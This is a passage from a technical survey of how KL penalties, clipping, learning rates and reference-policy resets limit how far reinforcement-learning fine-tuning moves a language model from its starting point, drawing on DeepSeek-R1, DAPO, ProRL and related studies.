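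In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) directly compared GRPO with and without the KL penalty, and also looked at tasks outside the training goal. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a small model that takes both images and text, on about 20,000 problems. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, the model scored 57.8% before this training, 60.5% after GRPO with the standard penalty, and 64.1% after GRPO without it. On a second test, MathVerse, the scores were 35.0%, 37.5% and 38.9% respectively.

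Without the penalty, the MathVista score rose quickly and later declined, while the penalised model's score kept rising slowly. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks, and its results varied less between checkpoints. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting, in which the policy loses knowledge that the reward doesn't preserve as it moves away from the reference.

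They then tried a penalty that depends on difficulty. Their method multiplies $\beta$ for correct rollouts by $1-e^{e(d-1)}$, where $d$ is the fraction of rollouts on the problem that are wrong, and applies the full penalty to wrong rollouts. A correct rollout gets 91% of the full penalty when one rollout in eight is wrong, but only 29% when seven are, so the model has more freedom to learn from a rare success. This version scored 66.1% on MathVista, better than either the constant penalty or none.

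That result weakens the case for removing the penalty completely, because a well-placed penalty did better even on the reasoning task. It comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and larger models may forget less. Still, it is more directly relevant to the small-update argument than the mathematics scores are. If a model gets worse at things nobody trained it on, it has changed outside the area its developers were rewarding, and a score on the training task wouldn't show this. Benchmarks of general ability don't measure dispositions either, but dispositions could change unnoticed in the same way.

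### DeepSeek-R1's small coefficient

DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in the recipe that others were trying to reproduce. It set the coefficient to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained from a base model using only RL, and for the first RL stage of DeepSeek-R1.

The penalty in the GRPO formula is weak, pushing down the log-probability of a token in a rollout with a strength of $\beta(1-u)$. If the policy has made the token ten times as likely as under the reference policy, the push is 0.0009. In a group with two correct rollouts out of eight, each correct rollout has a score of 1.73, so the reward pushes the same token upward almost 2,000 times as hard. The downward push never exceeds 0.001, however likely the token becomes. The limit on total divergence from the previous section is also loose, at roughly 1,000 nats for each point of reward gained.

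A penalty this small could still matter for wording that has no bearing on correctness. Such wording appears in both right and wrong rollouts, so its scores average out to about zero, and a weak but steady pull might outweigh them. But DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Late in R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, the penalty was therefore pulling the model toward a copy of itself from at most 400 steps earlier, rather than toward the base model.

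R1-Zero's results fit this calculation. With the penalty in place, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew to thousands of tokens, the kind of growth the penalty restricted in Open-Reasoner-Zero's test. Clipping was also loose. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an $\varepsilon$ of 10 for the first RL stage, which allows a token to become eleven times as likely before the limit applies. The penalty was very probably too weak to hold the model near its start wherever the reward favoured a change, though confirming this would require a matched run with the coefficient at zero.

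The penalty could occasionally push much harder in the other direction. If the policy samples a token that it has made a thousand times less likely than it was under the reference policy, $u$ is 1,000, and the penalty pushes the token's log-probability up with a strength of about 1, comparable to a typical score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that these large pushes add noise that can make training unstable. DeepSeek corrected the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. Some of the harm that other teams attributed to the penalty may therefore have come from how they estimated it.

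### What current recipes do

Removing the KL penalty is now common but far from universal. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. This would explain part of the disagreement between earlier studies, many of which tested only mathematics.

Smaller research projects also differ in whether they apply a KL penalty. *SARL* (2026), which rewards the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answers, sets the KL coefficient to 0.001. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, includes the KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to 0. A KL term in a published formula therefore does not prove that the developers applied a penalty.

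| Recipe | Penalty for leaving a reference policy | Details |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Yes | Coefficient 0.001; new reference every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | No | Term removed from GRPO |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Yes | Strength varies by domain; weak or absent for mathematics |
| *SARL* | Yes | Coefficient 0.001 |
| *DeepTool* | No | Coefficient 0 |
| TMax | No | Coefficient 0, according to *Lecture 10* |
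| GLM-5 | No | Removed to speed up improvement, according to *Lecture 10* |
| Kimi K3 | No | No reference policy at all, according to *Lecture 10* |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | No | No KL term in the published objective |

DeepSeek V4 is harder to classify. DeepSeek trained its specialist models using GRPO with settings close to those of its earlier work, and *DeepSeek-V4* mentions reference models when describing the training system, so some penalty probably remains. In the final stage, a different KL term pulls the model toward those specialists, which have already been through RL.

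Some people adopt these choices without deciding to, because they use their training software's default settings. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, examined seven open-source frameworks for RL on language models. One, TRL, sets the KL coefficient to zero by default, so anyone who keeps that setting trains without the penalty. Of DAPO's other changes, all seven frameworks offer asymmetric clipping and six offer dynamic sampling. By comparison, only 37 of the 1,598 general RL methods Pan counted had reached any of the seven.

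The recipes discussed here are all published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose whether they train their current models with a KL penalty, or how strong it is. In 2025, DAPO's developers complained that OpenAI had concealed key details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. The open recipes make it plausible that those companies also train their models with a weak penalty or none, but nobody outside them can confirm it.

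## Without the penalty, what still holds a model near its start?

Once developers remove the KL penalty, nothing in the training objective pulls a model back toward its starting point. Clipping and small learning rates still limit each update, and RL can only reinforce responses the model already produces. In short runs, these constraints usually keep a model closer to its start than supervised fine-tuning would, but they don't limit the total distance it can move.

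### Limits on each update

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Path Not Taken* that, even without a KL penalty, clipping limits the KL divergence of each small update to the order of ε², where ε is the clipping setting. They also found that the measured change per step stayed bounded during a DAPO run.

However, the limit resets with every batch. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to a question half the time, and each update raises the odds of "Yes" by 2%. Each update produces a divergence of at most 0.00005 nats. After 100 updates, the model answers "Yes" 88% of the time, and its divergence from the start is about 0.32 nats, more than 6,000 times that of any one update. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so the total divergence after many steps in the same direction is much larger than the sum of the divergences from each step.

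Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far a model moves on a single batch either. A token that passes the clipping limit stops contributing to the update, but other tokens still change the same weights and can push its probability further past the limit. In the simulated control tasks of *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), PPO, which relies on clipping, exceeded 0.04 nats of KL divergence per iteration in most environments, while an older algorithm with an explicit KL limit of 0.01 stayed near that limit. If developers make only one update per batch, clipping has no effect, because the policy they update is the same one that generated the rollouts.

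Without a KL penalty, the learning rate is the main limit on how far a model moves from its start. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives 0.000003 as a typical value for RL, and the paper's own runs became unstable above about 0.000005. With Adam, the usual optimiser, a weight typically moves by about the learning rate at each step. At the typical value, 400 steps in one direction would move a weight by about 0.0012, and 10,000 steps by about 0.03. Developers keep the rate low so that training doesn't collapse, but this doesn't limit how many steps they can take.

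### RL's Razor

Training a model on its own outputs also affects which policy it moves toward. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 8% of its attempts and by method B in 2%, and fails in the rest. Of all the policies that would solve the problem every time, the nearest in KL divergence keeps the old ratio, using A 80% of the time and B 20%. Its divergence from the original model is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A policy that always used B would be just as accurate, but its divergence would be ln 50, or 3.9 nats. Supervised training on worked examples of B leads to this second policy, whereas RL reinforces the model's own correct attempts, most of which use A.

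Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a version of this for pass-or-fail rewards. Under their assumptions, training without any penalty converges to the always-correct policy nearest the start. The optimal policy under a KL penalty approaches that same policy as β shrinks toward zero. But the proof treats training as a series of rounds, each of which fits the model almost fully to its own correct samples, whereas real training takes small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions. If the model had one adjustable score for each option in the example, the first gradient step would raise A's score four times as much as B's, so the final policy would favour A even more.

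Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in simulation. The RL runs had no KL penalty, and the language models made one pass through the data. For each task, the team trained dozens of models with RL and with SFT, then tested them on unrelated skills, including general knowledge and coding for the language models. As the RL models improved on the new task, their scores on the old ones hardly changed. The SFT models lost old skills as they improved, most sharply in mathematics.

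To find out what predicts this forgetting, the team used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It had learned to recognise clothing and to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, and they trained it further on the digits alone. The KL divergence between the starting and trained networks, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, whichever training method they used. The size of the weight change explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. These KL figures use the divergence of the starting model from the trained one, while the KL penalty uses the reverse. In the small network, the penalty's direction explained 93%.

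RL itself wasn't essential. The small network forgot even less than with RL when the team trained it on supervised labels drawn from the nearest accurate policy. In language models, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that the KL penalty didn't explain why models forget less with RL than with SFT. Supervised training could also avoid severe forgetting if the model regenerated its training examples at the start of each pass.

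This is the best evidence that removing the penalty doesn't make a model drift in an arbitrary direction. But it mostly shows that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, and the SFT models learned mathematics from answers by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with its own style. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, RL without the penalty lost more general ability than RL with it.

The nearest policy that solves a problem can also be far from the starting model, because the less often the model succeeds at the start, the more it must diverge to succeed every time. This distance grows as developers move to harder problems.

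### Why so few weights seem to change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* seems to offer further evidence that a model stays near its start without the penalty. Across ten models and seven algorithms, RL changed only about 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed at least 85%. The KL penalty made little difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged in a run that used it and 68.8% in a run that didn't.

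The share of changed weights says little about behaviour, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights by this measure, yet its AIME score rose about fivefold. The changes were also spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and they were almost full-rank. A rank-one change alters a layer's response to only one pattern in its input, whereas a full-rank change can alter its response to any input. (Tiny random noise is full-rank too, so this doesn't prove that the changes were large.)

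Later work traced much of the apparent sparsity to rounding. Models usually run with weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, which takes about 26 typical RL steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, where the small changes accumulate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% looked unchanged after rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that an update to a 30-billion-parameter model changed all but 0.54% of the weights in the 32-bit copy. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained entirely in 32-bit precision, performance was the same and the sparsity disappeared.

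The learning rate matters for the same reason. When Zhu and colleagues raised it, most of the sparsity vanished. They also criticised the original test, which counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001 and so could miss a large relative change in a tiny weight. With a test suited to bfloat16, they found that RL left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged.

Rounding doesn't explain everything. Zhu and colleagues found that separate RL runs from the same model tended to change the same weights. In one block of the network, the overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. RL also barely rotated the dominant directions of the weight matrices, while SFT rotated them noticeably. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rounding test to different kinds of training on Qwen3-8B. SFT left 8.1% of weights unchanged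 and RL left 77.2%. On-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's token probabilities on the model's own outputs, left 51.6%. RL's weight changes therefore seem to be smaller than SFT's, but it is wrong to say that RL leaves most of the network untouched.

### Measured drift with and without the penalty

Controlled measurements of KL divergence with and without the penalty are scarce. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared two RL-trained models with their base models, using a related measure of divergence at each token. There was almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, which has no penalty, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe that includes it. The recipes also differ in their data and clipping, so the penalty alone can't explain the gap. In a closer comparison on a 7-billion-parameter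 model, lowering DAPO's upper clipping setting from 0.28 to 0.2 was enough to reduce the number of changed positions.

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, varied only the KL penalty and measured behaviour instead of divergence. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics for 300 steps, cutting off every rollout at about 8,000 tokens and giving no reward to unfinished answers. They tested the model on AIME problems with the same limit and with a much higher one.

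| Model | AIME score, 8,000-token limit (%) | AIME score, 64,000-token limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| No KL penalty | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Coefficient 0.001 | 47.1 | 56.2 |
| Coefficient 0.01 | 32.4 | 70.1 |

Without the penalty, the model became much better at finishing within the token limit but lost much of its ability to benefit from a longer one. In repeated runs, its average response under the longer limit fell from about 27,000 tokens to 6,200. When the team made a version trained with a 4,000-token limit keep reasoning, its AIME score at the longer limit didn't improve, so the model hadn't merely learned to stop early.

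A KL coefficient of 0.001, used in DeepSeek-R1's first RL stage, made almost no difference. A coefficient of 0.01 preserved more of the original ability but lost nearly half of the gain at the shorter limit. Each row for a trained model comes from one run, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the small differences mean little. Still, 300 steps were enough to change how a model reasons, and a weaker version of the change appeared on science and coding problems.

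### Penalties that did not compute what developers intended

Some comparisons may understate what a KL penalty can do because they used a faulty one. Developers can't add up the divergence over every possible response, so they estimate it from the tokens the model samples. Training uses the gradient of this estimate, which can push the model in the wrong direction even when the estimate itself is correct on average.

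The simplest estimate, K1, is $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each sampled token. If developers add it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, the fixed reference policy drops out of the gradient. What remains averages to zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0.$$

This version adds noise and, on average, does not pull the model toward the reference, however large β is. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some runs became unstable, and the stable Qwen runs performed much like runs without a penalty. Subtracting K1 from the reward, as PPO-based RLHF does, gives the correct gradient when the model trains on fresh rollouts.

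GRPO's loss uses a different estimate, the $u-\ln u-1$ from the previous section, known as K3. It pulls the model toward the reference, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, and it ignores how an early token affects divergence later in the response. If the policy has made a token 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy, the intended penalty would push it down with a strength of 6.9β. GRPO's downward push never exceeds β, as in the DeepSeek-R1 calculation, so it limits such increases less than its formula suggests.

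Shah and colleagues compared the two working versions over 250 steps of mathematics training. With β at 0.05, putting K1 in the reward instead of using GRPO's version raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by about 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science, in relative terms. For Llama, the gains were about 16% and 4%. Larger coefficients still lowered scores, even with the correct gradient.

Replacing K1 with K2, which is half the square of K1, is also a simple fix for a penalty in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2 gives the right gradient at each token, even though its value is wrong. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, and found that K2 was stable, while K1 in the loss let the policy drift freely. So a published KL coefficient is weak evidence that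 anything held the model in place, unless the developers also say how they applied it.

### From hundreds of steps to thousands

Most of these experiments lasted a few hundred steps and used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the link between KL divergence and forgetting is untested in the largest models.

A longer run doesn't necessarily move a model further from its start, because the model learns nothing more from problems it always solves. In the theorem behind RL's Razor, the end point depends on the starting model and the task, not on the number of steps. In practice, though, developers keep a long run productive by supplying problems the model can't yet solve reliably, and each of these can require further change. Habits that the reward doesn't cover can also drift, with no penalty to bring them back.

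RL's Razor is therefore a good reason to expect that RL, even in a long run, will move a model less than SFT on another model's answers would, but it sets no upper limit on the total change. The weights of released models suggest that long runs move a model further. Zhu and colleagues examined five models trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. The two from ProRL, trained for more than 3,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, kept 36% and 38% of their weights unchanged at bfloat16 precision. The other three, trained only on mathematics or code, kept 46% to 54% unchanged.

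## What happens when training runs for thousands of steps?

ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), a project at NVIDIA, trained a small model for about 2,000 steps in its first version and 3,000 in its second, several times longer than most of the experiments above. ProRL kept a KL penalty but repeatedly replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty could guarantee little about how close the model stayed to its starting point.

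### The ProRL recipe

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training set had about 136,000 problems: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 that tested whether the model followed instructions such as "three paragraphs". Programs scored all the answers. Mathematics and science answers passed or failed, while the other tasks allowed partial credit, such as for the share of tests that code passed.

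The model usually wrote 16 rollouts per problem, and each batch supplied four updates. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on the team's 32 GPUs. (*Scaling Up RL* mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* gives 2,000 for this model.)

ProRL was a sequence of eight runs, and the team changed something whenever progress stalled. Validation scores fell at the end of the first run, then rose again after the team reset the reference policy and continued with the same settings. In the third run, responses suddenly got longer because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop, so the team began to penalise responses that didn't end properly. The team doubled the number of rollouts to 32 in later runs and doubled the length limit to 16,000 tokens in the last one.

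*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and found 49.5% for the starting model and about 60% for the first ProRL model. The largest reported gain, 54.8 points, was on logic puzzles. That figure exaggerates the change in reasoning, because the starting model consistently put its answers in the wrong format and so failed even easy arithmetic tasks.

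### Entropy collapse

The main obstacle to a long run is entropy collapse, in which a model's rollouts become nearly identical. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

The entropy is 0.69 nats if a model is evenly split between two tokens and 0.06 nats if it chooses one of them 99% of the time.

Entropy can collapse quickly. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), entropy under ordinary GRPO started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero. Entropy also collapsed with only one update per batch, where clipping has no effect, so clipping can't be the whole cause. Updates that lowered entropy consistently outweighed those that raised it.

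ProRL tested several remedies for the collapse. Sampling rollouts at a temperature of 1.2 flattens the model's probabilities, so a 90–10 split between two tokens becomes about 86–14, but this only delayed the collapse. DAPO's higher upper clipping limit, an adjustable entropy bonus, and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 all worked better. The final recipe combined the KL penalty with DAPO's clipping.

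Such a small coefficient could still have an effect because GRPO's version of the penalty can be strong when a token has become very rare, though it does little to stop a token from becoming more common (see the calculations for DeepSeek-R1). The penalty probably preserved variety by keeping rare alternatives from disappearing, without keeping the model close to where it started.

Pushing entropy up can make training collapse. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) filtered updates by their effect on entropy while training a Qwen model to answer questions. When the filter let through more of the updates that raised entropy, the reward collapsed after about 700 gradient steps. When it instead removed more of the updates that lowered entropy, the reward collapsed after about 150 steps.

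High token entropy also doesn't guarantee varied answers. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL with its starting model on mathematics problems. Average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, so ProRL had prevented entropy collapse by the usual measure, but the entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The answers became more uniform partly because the model was right more often.

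### Why ProRL kept the penalty

DAPO and similar recipes dropped the KL penalty on the grounds that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. *Scaling Up RL* argues that this often applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. ProRL's starting model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so the team saw more value in staying close to it. They also found that the penalty made training more stable and preserved entropy.

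The starting model can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork-OR1 also began from a distilled model and the KL penalty still limited its improvement. ProRL ran into a similar problem when the penalty grew until it dominated the objective and updates shrank. ProRL kept the penalty but reset the reference policy.

In a hard reset, the team copied the current policy into the reference and cleared the optimiser's memory of recent updates. This returned both the divergence from the reference and the penalty to zero. In one test, the team extended the first run without a reset, and the model's score on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. A reset restored progress, but clearing the optimiser's memory may have contributed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the new reference.

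NVIDIA's ProRL v2 (Hu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) resets the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence jumps or validation scores stall, without resetting the optimiser. It computes the KL penalty with the K2 estimator, which gives the correct gradient at each token. But NVIDIA set the KL coefficient to zero in the RL stage of its later Nemotron 3 Nano model, according to *Stage 2*, its documentation for that stage.

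### Problems the starting model failed

Hu and colleagues wanted to go beyond "re-sampling familiar solutions", and NVIDIA reports strong pass rates on tasks where the starting model always failed. *The Invisible Leash*, four of whose authors also worked on ProRL, is less favourable. It gave each model up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and up to 2,048 at most others, then counted the problems each model solved at least once.

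| Result for ProRL v2 and its starting model | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both solved it | 2,388 |
| Only ProRL v2 solved it | 48 |
| Only the starting model solved it | 175 |
| Neither solved it | 793 |

Of the 48 new successes, only nine were in mathematics. The first ProRL model gained 36 problems and lost 163. On SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, it gained three and lost 26, which is unsurprising because its training mix had no factual questions.

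These counts are somewhat noisy. A model that fails 2,048 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 0.15%, so the starting model may have been able to solve some of the 48 problems. Chance could also account for some of the losses, but it doesn't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one.

The puzzle results follow three patterns. On arc_1d (transforming a row of digits), boxnet (a planning task) and colouring graphs with 20 vertices, ProRL stayed ahead however many attempts the starting model had. On another set of hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL scored 96% on a single attempt against the starting model's 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% against the starting model's 4% with one attempt, but fell behind with 1,024 attempts, scoring 30% against 40%.

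Wu and colleagues suggest that the real gains may come from combining steps the starting model could already do separately, or from writing answers more reliably in the required format. Format alone is a less likely explanation here than for ProRL's original scores, because they corrected many formatting errors in the starting model's answers before scoring them.

ProRL often made no meaningful progress on other puzzles, especially in the categories for abstract grid patterns, code, cognition and games. *Scaling Up RL* attributes these failures to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggests supplying them with more supervised fine-tuning before RL. On this evidence, thousands of steps mostly made existing successes more reliable, though they did add a few. (Whether that holds for long training in general is a wider dispute.)

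That is some support for the claim that RL selects among behaviours the model already has. It doesn't show that the model stayed close to its start, because losing 175 problems is also a change. Wu and colleagues found another sign of change when they measured how well each model predicted solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. On AIME 2024 problems that neither model solved, perplexity (lower means better prediction) rose from 8.8 for the starting model to 14.9 for the trained model.

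### Longer and broader runs

Progress slowed after 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training ProRL v2 in one run with the usual 16 rollouts per problem and another with 512. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* gives results from a longer version of the 512-rollout run.

| Training | Rollouts per problem | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Logic puzzles (%) |
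|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 2,000 steps | 16 | 60.1 | 51.4 | 59.1 |
| ProRL v2, 3,000 steps | 16 | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 225 further steps | 16 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 535 further steps | 16 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 419 further steps | 512 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 63.4 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the probabilities of answers the model does not sample. An update raises the probability of the correct answers in a group and lowers that of the wrong ones. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probabilities of unsampled answers shift too, and correct ones can become less likely. A solution with a 1% chance of being sampled is missing from 85% of groups of 16 rollouts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Liu and colleagues prove that this harmful effect fades as groups grow, although the proof covers only a single update of a simplified model.

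The broader run also used batches about eight times as large and a higher learning rate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of rollouts. At equal training time, the broader run beat ordinary ProRL by an average of about a third of a percentage point, a small but statistically clear difference. The longer run in the table took nearly three times as many hours as the 16-rollout run it is compared with.

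*DeepSearch* got past the plateau with a different method, exploring each problem as a branching tree of reasoning steps. It also removed the KL term and raised ProRL v2's mathematics average from 61.7% to 62.95% in 50 steps. It reports that ordinary training reached 62.08% and then fell to 62.02%, the same two scores as in *BroRL* but with more than three times as many steps. The two papers share authors and probably describe the same runs, so they aren't independent evidence of a plateau.

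Broader sampling also weakens the protection that short runs gave against rare behaviours. A behaviour with a 0.1% chance per rollout appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts and about 40% of groups of 512.

### How resets loosen the anchor

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 0.1% of its responses. Training raises this to 2%, then 20%, then 70%, and developers reset the reference after each stage. If nothing else about the responses changes, the formula for making one response more common gives these divergences:

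| Change | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0.04 |
| 2% to 20% | 0.30 |
| 20% to 70% | 0.58 |
| Sum of the three stages | 0.92 |
| 0.1% directly to 70% | 4.22 |

The KL divergence measured by the penalty never exceeds 0.58 nats, yet the model ends up 4.2 nats from where it began. The divergences from the individual stages add up to less than a quarter of that total because KL divergence doesn't add the way distances do. It weighs a change by how unlikely the new behaviour is under the reference policy, and a behaviour that was once very rare is no longer so unlikely after the reference is reset.

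Resetting the reference model can undo even a strong KL penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a behaviour and 0 for anything else, and the penalty coefficient is 1. The exact solution then multiplies the behaviour's odds by e, or about 2.7. With a fixed reference, a behaviour that starts at a probability of 0.1% would rise to only 0.27%, however long training lasted. If developers reset the reference after each completed stage, the odds grow by a factor of e each time, and after ten stages the probability is about 96%. In general, completing $k$ stages with coefficient β leads to the same policy as one stage with coefficient β/k.

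With a reset every 200 to 500 steps, ProRL v2's 3,000 steps would contain roughly 6 to 15 stages, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contained 26. Neither recipe used a strong KL penalty. Even with a fixed reference, ProRL's coefficient of 0.0001 allows 10,000 nats of divergence for each point of reward gained, which is practically no limit.

### A theory of coverage collapse

In November 2026, a theoretical paper gave a reason to reset the reference deliberately. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, ask which RL methods can make efficient use of a good starting model. They judge a model by its coverage, the average number of attempts it needs to produce a best possible response:

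$$\mathcal{C}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of best responses to prompt $x$. A lower value is better. If a model gives a best response one time in six to every prompt, its coverage is 6.

Their negative result is that ordinary RL can lose good coverage. They construct a problem with one prompt, where the starting model's coverage is at most 6. Training raises the average reward at every step, but it first makes the best response extremely rare. The time needed to recover then grows exponentially as the target reward gets closer to the best reward. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the collapse. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent it either, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy get near the best reward is too weak to stop the collapse.

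A simpler example shows how the best response can become less likely. Suppose a model gives a response worth 1 point 20% of the time and one worth 0.9 points 60% of the time, and spreads the rest over thousands of worthless responses. The update strengthens each response in proportion to both its probability and how far its reward exceeds the average of 0.74. The 0.9-point response is three times as common as the best one, so it gains fastest. The best response becomes slightly less likely, and later updates strengthen it less as it becomes rarer.

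This example works only if responses can earn partial credit. If rewards are pass or fail and each prompt has its own adjustable scores, as in the proof, a rising average reward on a prompt means correct responses to it are becoming more common. Coverage collapse would then need another cause, such as sampling noise or interference between prompts. ProRL gave partial credit for code and puzzles, but not for mathematics.

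The positive result concerns a series of stages, each with a KL penalty toward the latest policy. If training solves every stage accurately enough, then after $T$ stages the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\beta\ln(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}})}{T},$$

where $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the starting model's coverage. For most prompts, the policy also never becomes less than half as likely as the starting model to give a best response. With a coverage of 6 and a coefficient of 1, 50 stages are enough to come within 0.05 points of the best reward.

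According to the theory, resets help when the penalty is strong enough to make each stage a small, easy improvement and training nearly finishes that improvement before the next reset. The second condition is demanding: in the 50-stage example, the theorem requires each stage to end within about 0.0000002 nats of its exact solution. In practice, developers often make only one to four updates per batch, and Huang and colleagues say that many recipes either omit the penalty or treat it much like one with a fixed reference. ProRL's penalty is far weaker than those they recommend, so the theory supports its use of resets more than its settings.

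The full guarantees, which also limit the number of samples and updates, apply to models that learn only the weights on fixed features, with rewards that depend on those features in a simple way. The theory also treats a response as a single choice, not a sequence of tokens, and doesn't yet cover agents that act over many turns.

### What the penalty's presence implies

Preserving coverage, in the theory's sense, is different from keeping a model near its start. A policy can fully preserve coverage while moving as far as the reward moves it, and Huang and colleagues value resets for allowing this.

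If training solved every stage exactly, the model would keep its old habits wherever they didn't affect the reward, even after many resets. Real training isn't exact, and that is mainly why resets weaken the small-update argument. Suppose some unrewarded habit drifts by accident from 1% of responses to 5%. A fixed reference keeps pulling it back toward 1%, but after a reset the penalty pulls it toward 5% instead.

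Using a KL penalty is therefore very weak evidence that a model stayed near its start. To support that claim, the penalty must have a fixed reference, a coefficient large enough to matter and an estimator that pulls the model toward the reference. ProRL's first version used a tiny coefficient and repeatedly reset its reference. Its original reference, like Skywork-OR1's, was also a distilled model rather than a base model. Measuring the final model's divergence from the original model is a better test, because divergence from the current reference returns to zero at every reset.

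## How much compute goes into reinforcement learning?

A long run isn't necessarily expensive. ProRL's first 2,000 steps took about 16,000 GPU-hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, those steps would cost $24,000 to $48,000. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and the published timeline of that run covers only 30 steps.

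Only xAI has said that its RL compute reached the scale of pretraining. It said this about Grok 4 in 2025 and gave no amounts. The figures for open developers are lower. DeepSeek puts all its post-training, including RL, at more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. Xiaomi's RL used roughly 1% or less as many arithmetic operations as pretraining, though it perhaps cost 6% to 29% as much in dollars. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how RL compares with pretraining for their current models.

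### The record since 2024

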